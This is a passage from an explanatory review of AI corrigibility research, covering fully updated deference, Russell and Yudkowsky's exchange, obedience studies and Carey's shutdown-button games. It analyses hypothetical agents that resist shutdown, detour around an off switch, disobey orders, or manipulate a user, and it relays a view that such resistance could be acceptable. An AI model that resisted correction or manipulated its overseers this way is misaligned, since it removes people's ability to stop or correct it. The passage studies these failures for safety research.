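Suppose instead that the robot can learn nothing from their behaviour because they would plant the same garden whatever they wanted. The robot would leave the work to them only if that garden were worth more on average than its own mixture. But if the robot is the better gardener, it could plant that garden at least as well itself.

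The designer could also give the robot uncertainty that is unrelated to human behaviour and that no observation can resolve. The family's garden would then match the true objective only one time in three, so shutting down would be worth 6/3 = 2. Like any expected-value maximiser with nothing left to learn, the robot would act on the average, so it would make the mixture instead and resist anyone who tried to stop it.

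The robot therefore has no lasting reason to defer, whether or not human behaviour reveals the objective. It may have a temporary one, because learning takes time. If learning the family's wishes took so long that a garden would be worth half as much by then, staying on would be worth about 5 and the robot would shut down. Slow or resource-intensive learning can preserve deference for a while, but the robot's incentive changes once it finds a faster way to learn.

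### Whether resistance does any harm

The garden robot that refuses to shut down gives the family a garden worth 10 instead of 6. If the true objective is among those it considers, and it learns correctly from what people do, its resistance is good for them. A commenter on *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, dismisses the problem of fully updated deference for this reason. The commenter has other objections to reward uncertainty, but if those were resolved, an AI that prevented people from shutting it down would seem fine to the commenter, since it would be aligned with their interests without being corrigible.

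On this view, the prior is at fault. Suppose the family wants to keep an old orchard, and the robot has never considered this. It will study them carefully, decide which of its three gardens best fits the evidence, and cut down the trees.

Yudkowsky agrees that a good enough prior would solve the problem. If designers knew how to write one that reliably led to the right values, they could let the AI improve itself at any speed. But they want an off switch because they don't trust themselves to write such a prior. According to Arbital, as of 2017 nobody had made a formal proposal for such a prior that critics had not immediately rejected.

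This insurance is valuable to the family because what they want may be missing from the robot's list. Let q be the probability that it is missing, and suppose that the robot's garden would then be worth −100 to them. Leaving the robot on is worth 10 × (1 − q) − 100 × q, and shutting it down is worth 6, so they should shut it down if q is above about 3.6%. However, the robot puts q at zero, and no evidence can raise a Bayesian probability of zero, so it has no reason to let them act on this doubt.

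They also can't easily correct the robot's list of possible objectives. The robot currently believes that it would sometimes make a worse garden if it considered orchards, so it has the same reason to resist a change to its prior as a robot with a fixed objective has to resist a change to that objective. In this respect, reward uncertainty moves the problem from the objective to the prior over objectives.

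Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, is more hopeful. He argues that an agent with only a rough idea of its overseer's preferences still knows that she wants it to understand them better, so it should help her correct it (quoted in Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, 2025). This would work in the garden if the robot took what the family said about the orchard as a correction to its idea of what they want. If it interpreted everything they said as evidence about vegetables, flowers and lawns, it would still cut down the trees, even though it welcomed their advice.

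### Russell and Yudkowsky's exchange

The blogger Scott Alexander described the dispute in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) and published replies from Russell and Yudkowsky. (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley.) In Alexander's version, an AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour but doesn't know which colour that is. The humans argue that it should let them shut it down, because they will fill the universe with things they like, many of them in that colour. The AI asks them what their favourite colour is, they answer red, and it kills them and makes red paperclips. This AI, like the one in Soares and colleagues' example that was unsure which drug would satisfy people, is uncertain about a detail but not about the part its designers got wrong.

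Russell objected that such an AI is completely certain of something very bad. He thought this could happen only if somebody had given it a prior in which people want paperclips in one of three colours and every other objective has zero probability. An agent that starts from a weak prior and gradually narrows it down would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing.

Yudkowsky replied that the agent stops exploring once it no longer expects to find evidence worth collecting, even if it is still uncertain. It then acts on the average of the objectives it still considers possible. He expects that average to be disastrously far from human values under any learning rule anyone currently knows how to state.

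Alexander also argued that an agent would resist shutdown even if its final objective differed from the true one by only 0.1%. Russell answered that people would probably still be far better off than on their own if they got at least 99.9% of the value they would have got from the true objective.

Russell's answer is right on that assumption, but the assumption is about results, and a small error in an objective can have a large effect on results. Suppose the robot's objective includes 999 of the 1,000 things people need, and the robot sacrifices the missing one completely. People lose everything if the missing one is breathable air, although they would lose only 0.1% if the values of these things added up and each counted equally.

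Russell replied that staying on to learn ("do nothing, keep observing") is itself an action, so the off-switch game applies to it too. If the robot isn't sure that people will allow this, perhaps because it is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, it has a reason to let them decide. He saw no problem if continuing to observe is guaranteed to be harmless.

In the garden, this reply works if the robot thinks that its mere presence could be harmful. We can add a fourth possibility, with a prior probability of 1%, in which staying on does harm worth −100 whatever the robot plants. If the family would certainly press the switch in that case, and would otherwise press it by mistake 5% of the time, then a press leads the robot to raise the probability of harm from 1% to about 17%. Staying on is then worth about −8.5, so the robot shuts down. With a prior probability of only 0.1%, a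 press raises the probability to about 2%, staying on is worth 7.8, and the robot treats the press as a mistake.

So a robot can defer to people who want it to stop observing if it gives enough weight to the possibility that observing is harmful. But it can also learn whether observing is harmful. If it establishes beyond reasonable doubt that observing does no harm, it again has a reason to ignore the switch, and what it does after observing may still be harmful.

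Russell also objected to Alexander's suggestion that teaching a machine to learn what people want, instead of writing it down, only moves the difficulty up a level, since someone still has to write correct rules for learning. Russell compared the task to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number. Writing a correct algorithm is real progress over guessing the answer, even though someone has to get the algorithm right. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct learning rule would probably be much simpler than a full description of human preferences. But he thought that an AI with a correct rule would never need correcting, and that if the designers left out a line of code, the AI would not let them put it back.

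Alexander declined to judge between them, but thought they disagreed about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of what people want that couldn't be corrected. This could happen if the agent's prior leaves out the truth, as in the orchard example. An agent whose prior includes the truth can still reach the wrong conclusion if it misunderstands how people's behaviour relates to what they want.

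*Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*, a review of Russell's 2019 book by someone who had worked at his centre for two summers, finds that the book only partly answers the objection. Russell proposes ensuring that the true objective is among the candidates and letting the agent add features it didn't previously know about. The reviewer can't see how this stops an agent from working out how a person would behave in every situation, extracting that person's preferences and then refusing correction. But the reviewer says this may be fine if the agent extracts the preferences reliably.

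The reviewer is more concerned about how many things have to go right. The agent needs a good model of human mistakes and of what people believe, and it must also identify which part of its model of the world is the human whose preferences it should learn. If it extracts preferences from something slightly different, the result could be tragic. The reviewer prefers designs in which errors do less damage, such as an agent that takes whichever action it predicts a person would rate most highly after thinking about it at length. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that this design also needs somebody to define "thinking about it at length".

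### Time to correct the prior

A fully updated agent is an idealization, and people might never have to deal with one. If researchers improve their models of human preferences quickly enough, they could replace each agent while it still has more to learn about those preferences. Each agent would then need to defer only until its replacement is ready.

Gillen doubts that this process would find the important errors. He compares it to building a new type of cargo ship that can be tested only on a lake but has to survive a storm after ten years at sea. Once the builders have fixed every leak they see on the lake, they learn little from more tests there and need a theory of how the ocean differs. He thinks AI developers lack such a theory, and that training against each visible fault may hide its cause without removing it.

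The garden robot would pass any number of tests in gardens without orchards. While it was still deferring, the family would see it ask sensible questions and accept sensible corrections, so they would have no reason to look for a missing possibility. Gillen accepts that fixing visible problems improves the odds. He bases his conclusion that corrigibility is nearly certain to be lost this way on imagining how hypothetical designs could pass every test and fail later. He admits that this exercise could lead him to overestimate the risk, and it is weaker evidence than an experiment.

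### Doubts that survive the evidence

Yudkowsky suggests looking for an agent that, even after taking all the evidence into account, still believes its reasoning about its objective may be flawed. When people try to shut it down, it should conclude that even its fully updated judgement is worse than theirs. This is difficult because an ordinary Bayesian agent treats their attempt as one more piece of evidence, revises its beliefs, and then trusts the revised beliefs.

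He compares this with Death in Damascus, a puzzle from decision theory. Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that whether he stays in Damascus or flees to Aleppo, he will have chosen the city where he dies. Each time the man settles on a city, his choice is evidence that he should have chosen the other. The agent would likewise have to believe that any conclusion it reaches about its objective will be wrong, except that it should shut down. Yudkowsky doesn't know whether any decision theory supports such reasoning in a form that designers could use.

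A simpler idea is to reserve some probability for "none of the above". Suppose the garden robot sees a one-in-a-million chance that the true objective is missing from its list. Suppose also that the probability of the family rushing for the switch in terror is one in a billion if the true objective is any of those listed, and one half if it is not listed. If the family then rushes for the switch in terror, the robot should become 99.8% sure that its list is incomplete.

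This would make the robot much less stubborn, but its designer has to decide in advance how people would behave if they had an objective nobody has described, and what shutdown and continued operation would be worth under that objective. If the robot then adds orchards to its list, it will start learning about them, and it can foresee becoming fully updated about those as well.

Gillen says it is easy to construct a toy prior that never updates on certain abstract beliefs, but that building one into a realistic general-purpose reasoner would be an impressive achievement. To be useful, the agent would have to become confident about most things while never becoming confident about part of its own reasoning. He compares the agent to a person who follows fixed moral rules because they usually lead to good results. If she came to trust her own judgement completely, she would break a rule whenever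 breaking it looked better. Nayebi's agent avoids this difficulty because it has a separate, top-ranked reason to defer that doesn't depend on doubt.

### How caution changes as the agent learns

An agent that maximises expected reward can also be cautious while it expects to learn more. Suppose the desk robot's owner is away until tomorrow. Binning the papers tonight is worth 1. If waiting until she returns reduces the value of the outcome by 0.5, and she never errs, leaving the papers overnight is worth 7 − 0.5 = 6.5. The robot therefore leaves them, even though it can't ask anyone tonight and isn't risk-averse. If she were never coming back and it had no other way to learn, it would bin them.

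*utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* argues that when people expect an uncertain agent to be conservative, they have in mind an agent that expects to learn more about its objective. This expectation is what makes the agent careful, and uncertainty alone is not enough. The post measures how poorly the agent expects its current beliefs to approximate its later ones. This measure, called expected information gain, is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions, of the later beliefs from the present ones.

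For the desk robot with a 70/30 belief, an answer from an owner who never errs has an expected information gain of 0.88 bits. With a 99/1 belief, the gain is 0.08 bits. The robot in Lavaland that considers three lava weights equally likely has more uncertainty than either, at 1.58 bits. But if it can't learn anything about lava from what it observes, its expected information gain is zero, so the prospect of learning gives it no reason to be careful.

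This kind of caution has to fade, because the agent can't expect to learn more in total than it was uncertain about at the start. A robot with three equally likely objectives can expect to gain at most 1.58 bits of information about them from all its future observations. In the comments, the post's author concludes that the agent must already understand the true objective fairly well by the time it stops learning much. Another participant adds that this understanding needn't be perfect. A household robot that never discovers the ideal cleaning schedule is fine as long as it cleans fairly regularly.

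An exact worst-case planner takes into account every hypothesis with nonzero probability, however improbable. Ordinary noisy evidence makes a hypothesis less probable but never brings its probability to zero. A Bayesian agent that plans this way therefore stops considering a hypothesis only if it observes something that the hypothesis rules out.

Suppose lava is worth either −10 or 0 per cell, and the robot initially gives the harmful value a probability of one third. The four-step route across one lava cell is worth −14 if lava is harmful and −4 if it is harmless, and the detour is worth −8. The robot then receives independent reports that lava is harmless. Each report is nine times as likely if lava is harmless as if it is harmful. The table shows how the results of three ways of judging the lava route change as reports accumulate, along with the chance that 100 reward functions sampled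 at random from the robot's posterior include none in which lava is harmful.

| Reports | Probability that lava is harmful | Average | Average over worst tenth of cases | Worst case | Chance that the sample misses the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | −7.3 | −14 | −14 | practically zero |
| 1 | 5.3% | −4.5 | −9.3 | −14 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.6% | −4.1 | −4.6 | −14 | 54% |
| 3 | 0.07% | −4.0 | −4.1 | −14 | 93% |

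The robot that maximises expected reward crosses the lava from the start. One that plans using the average over the worst tenth of cases takes the detour until it has received two reports. The exact worst-case planner would still take the detour after a million reports, so its caution remains after full updating. It avoids lava even when lava is harmless, which makes it permanently less useful.

A worst-case planner that relies on a sample of hypotheses can lose its caution by chance. If the harmful hypothesis has a probability of 1%, a sample of 100 hypotheses has a 37% chance of leaving it out, and a robot that keeps that sample will ignore the danger until it draws another. If the robot draws a fresh sample for each decision, each sample will probably include the harmful hypothesis, but the robot has a 99% chance of missing it at least once in ten decisions.

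A larger sample delays this only slightly. The robot has a 54% chance of missing the danger after two reports if it samples 100 reward functions, and about a 50% chance after three reports if it samples 1,000. The chance of missing the danger also doesn't depend on how severe the danger is. If lava were worth −1,000 per cell instead of −10, the lava route would be worth about −10 on average after two reports, and even a robot indifferent to risk would take the detour, but a robot that samples 100 reward functions would still have a 54% chance of driving into the lava.

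## Robots with a wrong model of what people want

The garden robot would cut down the family's orchard because the orchard was missing from its list of things they might want. A gap like that can do harm long before a robot has finished learning. Two papers study this problem by modeling a robot that receives orders and can disobey them. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) worked out what a robot gains by disobeying when its model of the human is right, and what it loses when the model is wrong. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) put an error into the robot's reward function and asked whether a shutdown button would still help.

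### Orders as evidence

In each round of the obedience study, the human orders an action, and the robot can follow the order or take a different action. Both receive the human's reward, which is a weighted sum of the action's features, but only the human knows the weights. She is noisily rational. The robot estimates the weights from all her orders so far and takes the action that looks best under that estimate.

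Obedience is the probability that the robot does what the human ordered. The autonomy advantage is the extra reward the robot can expect compared with one that always obeys. This extra reward comes from overruling the human, unlike the incentive to wait in the off-switch game, which was the gain from letting her decide.

Suppose a kitchen robot makes its owner one drink a day. Her favourite is either coffee or tea, and the robot initially treats the two as equally likely. The favourite is worth 10 to her and the other drink is worth 0, and she orders her favourite 80% of the time. On the first day the robot makes what she orders, because the order is the only evidence it has. If she orders coffee on the first two days and tea on the third, coffee is four times as likely as tea to be her favourite, so the robot makes coffee.

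| Day | Obedience, owner errs 20% of the time | Autonomy advantage, same owner | Autonomy advantage, owner errs 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 84% | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 81% | 1.42 | 0.83 |
| 17 | 80% | 1.97 | 2.01 |
| In the long run | 80% | 2 | 4 |

The robot becomes less obedient as it learns because it gets better at recognising its owner's mistaken orders. Eventually it knows which drink she prefers and disobeys only when she orders the other one. An owner who makes more mistakes has more to gain from the robot in the long run, but her orders are weaker evidence of what she wants, so the robot takes longer to become useful to her.

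Milli and colleagues proved that a Bayesian robot with a correct model does at least as well on average as a blindly obedient one, since it can always choose to obey. Such a robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. With anyone else, it can have an autonomy advantage only if it sometimes disobeys. In their simulations, the robot chose among ten new actions in each round, and each action had ten features. They drew the weights and features from standard normal distributions and set the human's noise parameter β to 2. As in the kitchen example, the robot's autonomy advantage rose towards its maximum while its obedience fell, until it followed only optimal orders.

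### Missing and surplus features

All this assumes that the robot's model is right. Suppose the owner wants coffee in the morning and tea in the evening, and always orders what she wants. Two thirds of her orders come in the morning. If the robot's model doesn't include the time of day, the robot sees only that she orders coffee twice as often as tea. The only explanation its model allows is that she prefers coffee and often orders tea by mistake.

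Once the robot is convinced that she always prefers coffee, it makes coffee every time, which is worth 10 in the morning and 0 in the evening, or 6.7 on average. A blindly obedient robot would get 10, so the autonomy advantage is −3.3. More evidence only makes the robot more confident in its false belief. If it assumes that she orders the wrong drink 10% of the time, 20 orders for coffee and 10 for tea make it 3.5 billion times as likely that she always prefers coffee as that she always prefers tea, although neither is true.

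Milli and colleagues found the same effect when they hid some of the ten features from the simulated robot. It obeyed less often than it would have with the correct model, and its autonomy advantage could be negative. When they gave the robot extra features that had no effect on the human's reward, it obeyed more often than it needed to, but its autonomy advantage stayed positive and eventually reached the maximum.

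Surplus features make a robot more obedient because they give it more ways to explain an order without assuming a mistake. Suppose the robot serving the first owner, who has one favourite drink and orders it 80% of the time, keeps a separate estimate of her favourite for each day of the week. After three weeks it has only three orders for each day, so its obedience is 84% and its autonomy advantage is 0.96, as on day 3 in the table. Without the surplus feature, its advantage would already be almost 2. Milli and colleagues advise designers to include too many features rather than too few, because the surplus feature only slows the robot's learning, while the missing one makes it permanently wrong.

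*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) proposes a similar remedy for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on people's comparisons of its answers. The paper shows that the model being trained limits which reward functions DPO can express, so DPO may settle on the closest one available instead of the true one. The trained model can then reverse some of people's preferences or earn a lower average reward than before training, even with unlimited data and no errors beyond those the method allows for. The proposed fix adds degrees of freedom to the reward function.

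Benavoli and colleagues assume in their results that the robot and the human both know the prior, but they consider this unlikely in practice. They ask whether designers could choose priors that favour deferring. Surplus features are a partial answer, because in the obedience study a robot with them defers to the human for longer, though only until it learns that those features don't matter.

### A wrong estimate of how often people err

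A robot may also have the right features but misjudge how noisy the human's choices are. Milli and colleagues found that this error affects a Bayesian robot but not one that uses maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the observed orders most probable and ignores any prior.

Suppose the Bayesian kitchen robot starts out 90% sure that its owner prefers coffee, and her first order is for tea. If it assumes she errs 20% of the time, it still puts the probability that she prefers coffee at 69% and makes coffee. If it assumes she errs only 5% of the time, the probability that she prefers tea rises to 68% and it makes tea. Its choice depends on the assumed error rate because that rate determines how much evidence it takes to outweigh the prior. The maximum-likelihood robot has no prior, so it makes tea in both cases.

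The general proof uses the formula for a noisily rational human, who orders action a with a probability proportional to exp(θ·φ(a)/β), where θ is her weights, φ(a) is the action's features and β is her noise level. Her orders depend only on the ratio θ/β, so a robot that assumes twice the true noise infers weights twice as large as it otherwise would. Doubling every weight doubles the value of every action, so the best action stays the same.

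*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same argument to a robot that learns from demonstrations. The argument holds as long as the rescaled weights stay within the range the robot considers. But the size of the weights matters if the robot compares them with something whose value it already knows. A kitchen robot that has no idea which drink its owner wants would gain 5 units of value by finding out. If it assumed half the true noise, it would estimate this gain at 2.5 and choose not to ask if asking reduced the value by 3.

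The maximum-likelihood robot also tends to obey at the beginning. If any robot that acts on an estimate of the weights would follow the human's first order, the maximum-likelihood robot does so too, while a Bayesian robot with a strong prior may not. (The method needs a cap on the size of the weights, because after a single order the likelihood keeps rising as the weights grow.)

Timing explains the apparent conflict between this result and the simulations by Benavoli and colleagues, in which the robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. Their robot had to choose whether to defer before hearing the human's answer, and a robot that treats its estimate as certain expects to learn nothing from that answer. In the obedience study, the human gives the order first, and the robot changes its estimate in response. A robot with a single best estimate can therefore follow orders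 readily and still have no reason to ask for them.

Getting the amount of noise wrong is also a mild error. The proof still assumes that the human errs in the way the formula describes, with bad mistakes rarer than small ones. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't err this way.

### A trial period

Milli and colleagues also designed a test for missing features. During a trial period, the robot obeys every order and checks whether it would have followed each one if it had seen no others. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should almost always pass this check, failing only when no set of weights makes the ordered action the best one.

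Suppose three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The third action is best if the human's weights on the two features add up to more than zero, and the first is best if they add up to less than zero. The middle action is never the single best choice. If the human keeps ordering it, she probably cares about something the robot can't see. If the robot gets too many such orders during the trial, it keeps obeying permanently. Otherwise it starts to act on its own estimate.

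In the simulations, a trial of ten orders improved the results of robots with missing features and did no lasting harm to robots that had every feature. But the test detects only some missing features. If a robot sees just one feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature can be best, so it will often fail to explain an order. With ten randomly drawn actions and nine features, each action is best under some set of weights, so a robot that lacks one of the ten features always passes. Such a small gap may not matter much, but the kitchen robot's gap does, and that robot also passes because an order for coffee and an order for tea each make sense on their own.

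Carey objects that the trial can't detect errors in how the robot classifies actions. Suppose each round offers a better action and a worse one, and the robot's software records both as the same action. The human always chooses the better one, so the robot predicts her choices perfectly. After the trial, the robot carries out the worse one every time. If the better action was to shut down, the robot will ignore her orders to shut down.

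The trial measures how well the model fits the human's behaviour, but the danger comes from what the robot does afterwards. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the same gap in systems trained on people's preferences. It models the learned reward as a mixture of what people find acceptable and a spurious feature that happened to correlate with their approval. Such a reward can predict approval well in the training data, but a system that optimises it moves towards outputs with more of the spurious feature, and people may accept fewer of these outputs than before.

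### A sign error

In Carey's own examples, a robot is uncertain about the right parameter and learns it correctly, but its reward function contains a mistake elsewhere. The robot chooses between a safe route, worth 1, and a risky route, worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Only the human knows θ, and the robot learns about it from the route she recommends. In 10% of cases, however, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the robot values the risky route at 2 + 52θ. The robot does not account for the possibility of this error.

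| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 1 | 1 |
| Risky route, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky route, according to the faulty robot | 2 | 54 |

The faulty robot takes the risky route whatever the human recommends, because it calculates a reward of 2 or 54 for that route and only 1 for the safe one. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1. The human loses 50 in each of these cases, which lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so she can't make up the loss with better recommendations. If she always names the better route, the expected value is 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.05 × 2 − 2.5 = −1.05, and she would be better off without the robot. With these rewards and this strategy, she is better off without it whenever the chance of a sign error is above about 5.9%.

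The robot's uncertainty about θ doesn't help, since the error is in a part of the reward function that the robot treats as certain. If it had assigned 10% probability to the plus sign and 90% to the minus, it would have valued the risky route at 0.9 × −50 + 0.1 × 54 = −39.6 when θ is 1, and taken the safe route. Reward uncertainty can therefore protect against a sign error, but only if the programmers thought of that error beforehand.

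Carey then adds a shutdown button to the risky route. Once the robot has set out, the human can order it to shut down, which gives a payoff of 0. The faulty robot ignores the order because it expects a payoff of 54 from continuing, so the button changes nothing.

If the programmers hard-wire the robot to stop whenever the human orders it to, she can recommend the safe route every time and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. A correct robot follows her recommendation and earns 1, while a faulty one sets out on the risky route and gets 0 when she stops it. The expected value is now 0.9.

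This works only if the robot can't avoid the button. In the next version of the game, another path leads to the same place without passing it. The faulty robot knows it will have to obey a shutdown order, and it assumes people occasionally give the wrong one. Even a 0.1% chance of losing 54 is worth avoiding if the detour loses nothing, so the robot goes around the button and the loss of 2.5 returns.

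Carey tried two repairs. The first gives the robot a large reward for shutting down, but then robots with a correct model shut down too, and the expected value falls to zero. The second gives the robot exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing, much like the compensation that Soares and colleagues had studied. This works if going around the button loses the robot a little reward, but fails if the detour gains it a little, perhaps because the robot can use the button's parts for something else.

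Carey chose these numbers to produce a loss, so the games show that such failures are possible but not how common they are. He argues that the failures matter because people need a shutdown button when other precautions have failed, and a button that works only if the prior, the reward function and the list of actions are all free of serious errors won't work then. He would prefer a small, separately verified piece of code that can stop the robot even if much of the rest of the system is wrong, and that the robot has no incentive to remove. He thinks such a system could probably be described as an assistance game, but he doesn't construct one.

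### When an agent in an assistance game shuts down as it should

*The Veto Variable* (2026) takes the two papers to mean that the off-switch result weakens if the agent is overconfident or the human is irrational. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, had already turned such limits into exact conditions. They call an agent shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever the human, given what she knows, would be better off if it did. It may also shut down when it doesn't need to. They proved that an agent in an assistance game is shutdown aligned if four things are true:

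- By the time it decides, the agent knows what the human values.
- Its decision settles whether it shuts down.
- She never asks it to shut down when she would be better off if it continued.
- Apart from her own values, the agent knows everything she knew when she made her request.

The earlier examples violate these conditions in different ways. The first condition fails for the kitchen robot and Carey's faulty robot, which are both wrongly sure of what the human values. The second fails if an agent has handed its work to other programs that keep running after it stops. The third fails in the obedience study because the noisily rational human sometimes gives the wrong order. The fourth fails in the File Deletion Game because only the woman knew which version of the operating system she had.

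Shutdown alignment doesn't require the agent to obey. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot whose user may or may not want to continue a conversation. The chatbot manipulates her into asking for the opposite of what she wants, then does the opposite of what she asks. It stops exactly when she would want it to, so it is shutdown aligned. But if her values changed so that she only wanted it to obey her, this chatbot would give her a utility of −1, compared with 0 if it shut down.

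Carey and Everitt therefore define a stricter property, shutdown instructability. An agent with this property shuts down whenever the human asks, makes sure she asks whenever she needs to, and never puts her in a position where shutting it down would leave her worse off than a neutral outcome. The last requirement stops the agent from making itself indispensable.

A shutdown-aligned agent has a slightly weaker form of this property if it meets the last requirement, doesn't always shut down, controls its own shutdown and remains uncertain enough about the human's values. It is uncertain enough if, whenever she might ask it to shut down or might fail to ask when she should, it can't rule out that shutting down is better for her. These conditions are hard to combine with the earlier four, because an agent has to know her values to be sure of shutting down when it should, but has to stay uncertain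 about them for the new conditions to guarantee that it follows her orders. Carey and Everitt say that both sets of assumptions hold only in restricted circumstances.

An agent can also do harm when it has a wrong prior about how people respond to manipulation. In one example, an operator wants one of three actions, each equally likely, and tells the agent which. If the agent manipulates her first, her report is distorted in one of two ways, depending on what she is like. An agent that knows which way can infer what she wants from the distorted report, and it gets slightly more than 2/3 on average. An agent that assumes the wrong distortion gets −2/3. An agent that does as she says without manipulating her gets 2/3, whichever kind of operator she is. An agent that puts more probability on the wrong kind of operator therefore manipulates her for a tiny expected gain and does worse than if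 it had shut down.

### Harm the robot cannot represent

Conservatism has the same weakness. A worst-case planner avoids lava only if at least one of the reward functions it considers makes lava bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that inverse reward design can't be expected to work well unless the prior gives weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. Their example is a robot that sees each terrain only as a mixture of red, green and blue, when no weighted sum of the three colours is likely to match what the designer wants.

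In a made-up example, dirt has the colour (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) in red, green and blue, grass is (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), and the target is bright yellow, (1, 1, 0). Alice's rewards are 0.1 for dirt, −0.2 for grass and 1 for the target, as in the Lavaland experiments. Only one set of weights on the colours gives all three rewards, about 0.83 for red, 0.17 for green and −2.33 for blue. With these weights, pure red lava, (1, 0, 0), is worth 0.83, almost as much as the target. If the robot has learned the three familiar rewards exactly, it has only one reward function to consider, so its worst case for lava is also 0.83, and it drives in as readily as a robot that doesn't plan for the worst case.

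In practice, inverse reward design learns from the behaviour that a proxy produces, so the robot would stay somewhat unsure of the weights. But no amount of doubt about the weights would protect it from quicksand whose colour is exactly halfway between dirt and the target. Every weighted sum of the colours gives quicksand a value halfway between the values of dirt and the target. As long as the robot believes that the target is better than dirt, quicksand looks better than dirt under every reward function it considers, including the worst one. Likewise, an ensemble of reward models doesn't protect a cautious system from an error that all the models share. Liu and colleagues' main method avoids part of the problem because it doesn't require the reward to be a weighted sum of known features.

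In the Lavaland test with raw observations, the 50 numbers for each cell allowed reward functions that penalised lava. More features therefore make a robot more cautious, just as they made the simulated robot in the obedience study more obedient. The obedient robot eventually learns that a surplus feature doesn't matter, but a worst-case planner may have no evidence about it. If the planner has a surplus feature for shade and was trained only in full sun, it will avoid every shadow until somebody tells it not to.

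Inverse reward design can also use a wrong model of the designer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the designer's errors as random and independent, and say that future models should allow for systematic ones. In the earlier grass example, one proxy made it about 8 times as likely that Alice minds grass as that she doesn't. Three proxies from similar environments, treated as independent, would make it about 560 times as likely. If she wrote all three using the same faulty simulator, they might provide no more evidence than one, and the robot would be far too confident that she minds grass.

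### How accurate the model has to be

Nobody has a perfect model of human behaviour, so these methods are useful only if small errors in the model do limited damage. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) showed that tiny biases in a person's behaviour, if chosen by an adversary, can make the inferred reward function arbitrarily wrong. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward function grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model, so better models of people lead to better inferences.

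*Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed a robot's inferences far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks towards a nearby reward because she can't see a larger one further away. A robot that assumes she is noisily rational concludes that the distant reward isn't worth much to her.

A robot can make a similar mistake about which options a person considered. Suppose a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts because she didn't notice the cheap one. A robot that assumes she saw both may conclude that she likes paying more. According to *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), in the most extreme case the robot believes the person chose the option that is worst under her true reward function, so it updates towards the opposite of what she wants. This would have the same effect as Carey's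 sign error, even if the code were correct.

Behaviour alone can't rule out such reversals. A person who wants tea and orders it behaves exactly like one who wants coffee but always orders the opposite of what she wants. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) therefore proposes collecting examples of how people behave in tasks where their reward function is already known. The robot can then learn from these examples how behaviour relates to rewards, instead of assuming a model of human error. But it must still assume that people behave in new tasks much as they did in the known ones.

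A learner can also settle on a false answer without any sign that it is wrong. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a method for learning someone's attitude to risk from their choices. In one test, the person's true attitude combined three measures of risk, two of which used a threshold of 80%. The learner's list of candidates didn't include this combination, but it did include one that used 70% instead, and the learner's probability for that one rose to 1. This is a good result if an approximate answer is enough, but it is less reassuring for deference, because a robot that is certain of its answer has no reason to ask whether it is slightly wrong.

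Another 2026 paper, *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, found that in continuous environments the reward function it recovered was only as good as the features available. Fixing three of the weights at 1, instead of their true values of 8, 3 and 8, hardly hurt performance because those features played little part in the task. The weight on lava didn't matter in Lavaland's training maps either, but an error in it became dangerous once the robot left them.

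In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use the demonstrations to look for features that people have failed to specify. If a person cares about a feature and demonstrates it well, it should vary little from one demonstration to the next. If a robot arm always carries a cup upright but at very different heights, the demonstrations give a lot of information about tilt and little about height. The robot tells the person in plain language which features it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that address them. In a simulated tabletop task and a study in which people taught a real robot arm, these requests led to more accurate reward functions than random requests or passive observation.

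*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) builds on this and uses the detected gaps to choose which comparisons to ask the person about. It assumes that the robot already has a list of features that might matter. In the kitchen, the robot could learn that its owner cares about the time of day if time were on the list. Otherwise, it can't ask about time, and her demonstrations will seem to show only that she is indecisive about coffee.

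## Trained systems: a building assistant and reward models for language models

The kitchen robot had to consider two drinks and the garden robot three gardens. A useful assistant faces far more possible objectives than anyone could list, so it has to learn from data which ones are likely. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant this way to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. The assistant doesn't know which of more than 10^400 possible houses its partner wants, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible objectives.

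### A building partner in Minecraft

The human and the assistant share a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and each cell is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. Only the human can see the blueprint of the house they are building. Each can move, place a block, break one or do nothing. The pair receives a reward of 1 for an action that brings the grid a step closer to the blueprint, and −1 for one that takes it a step further away.

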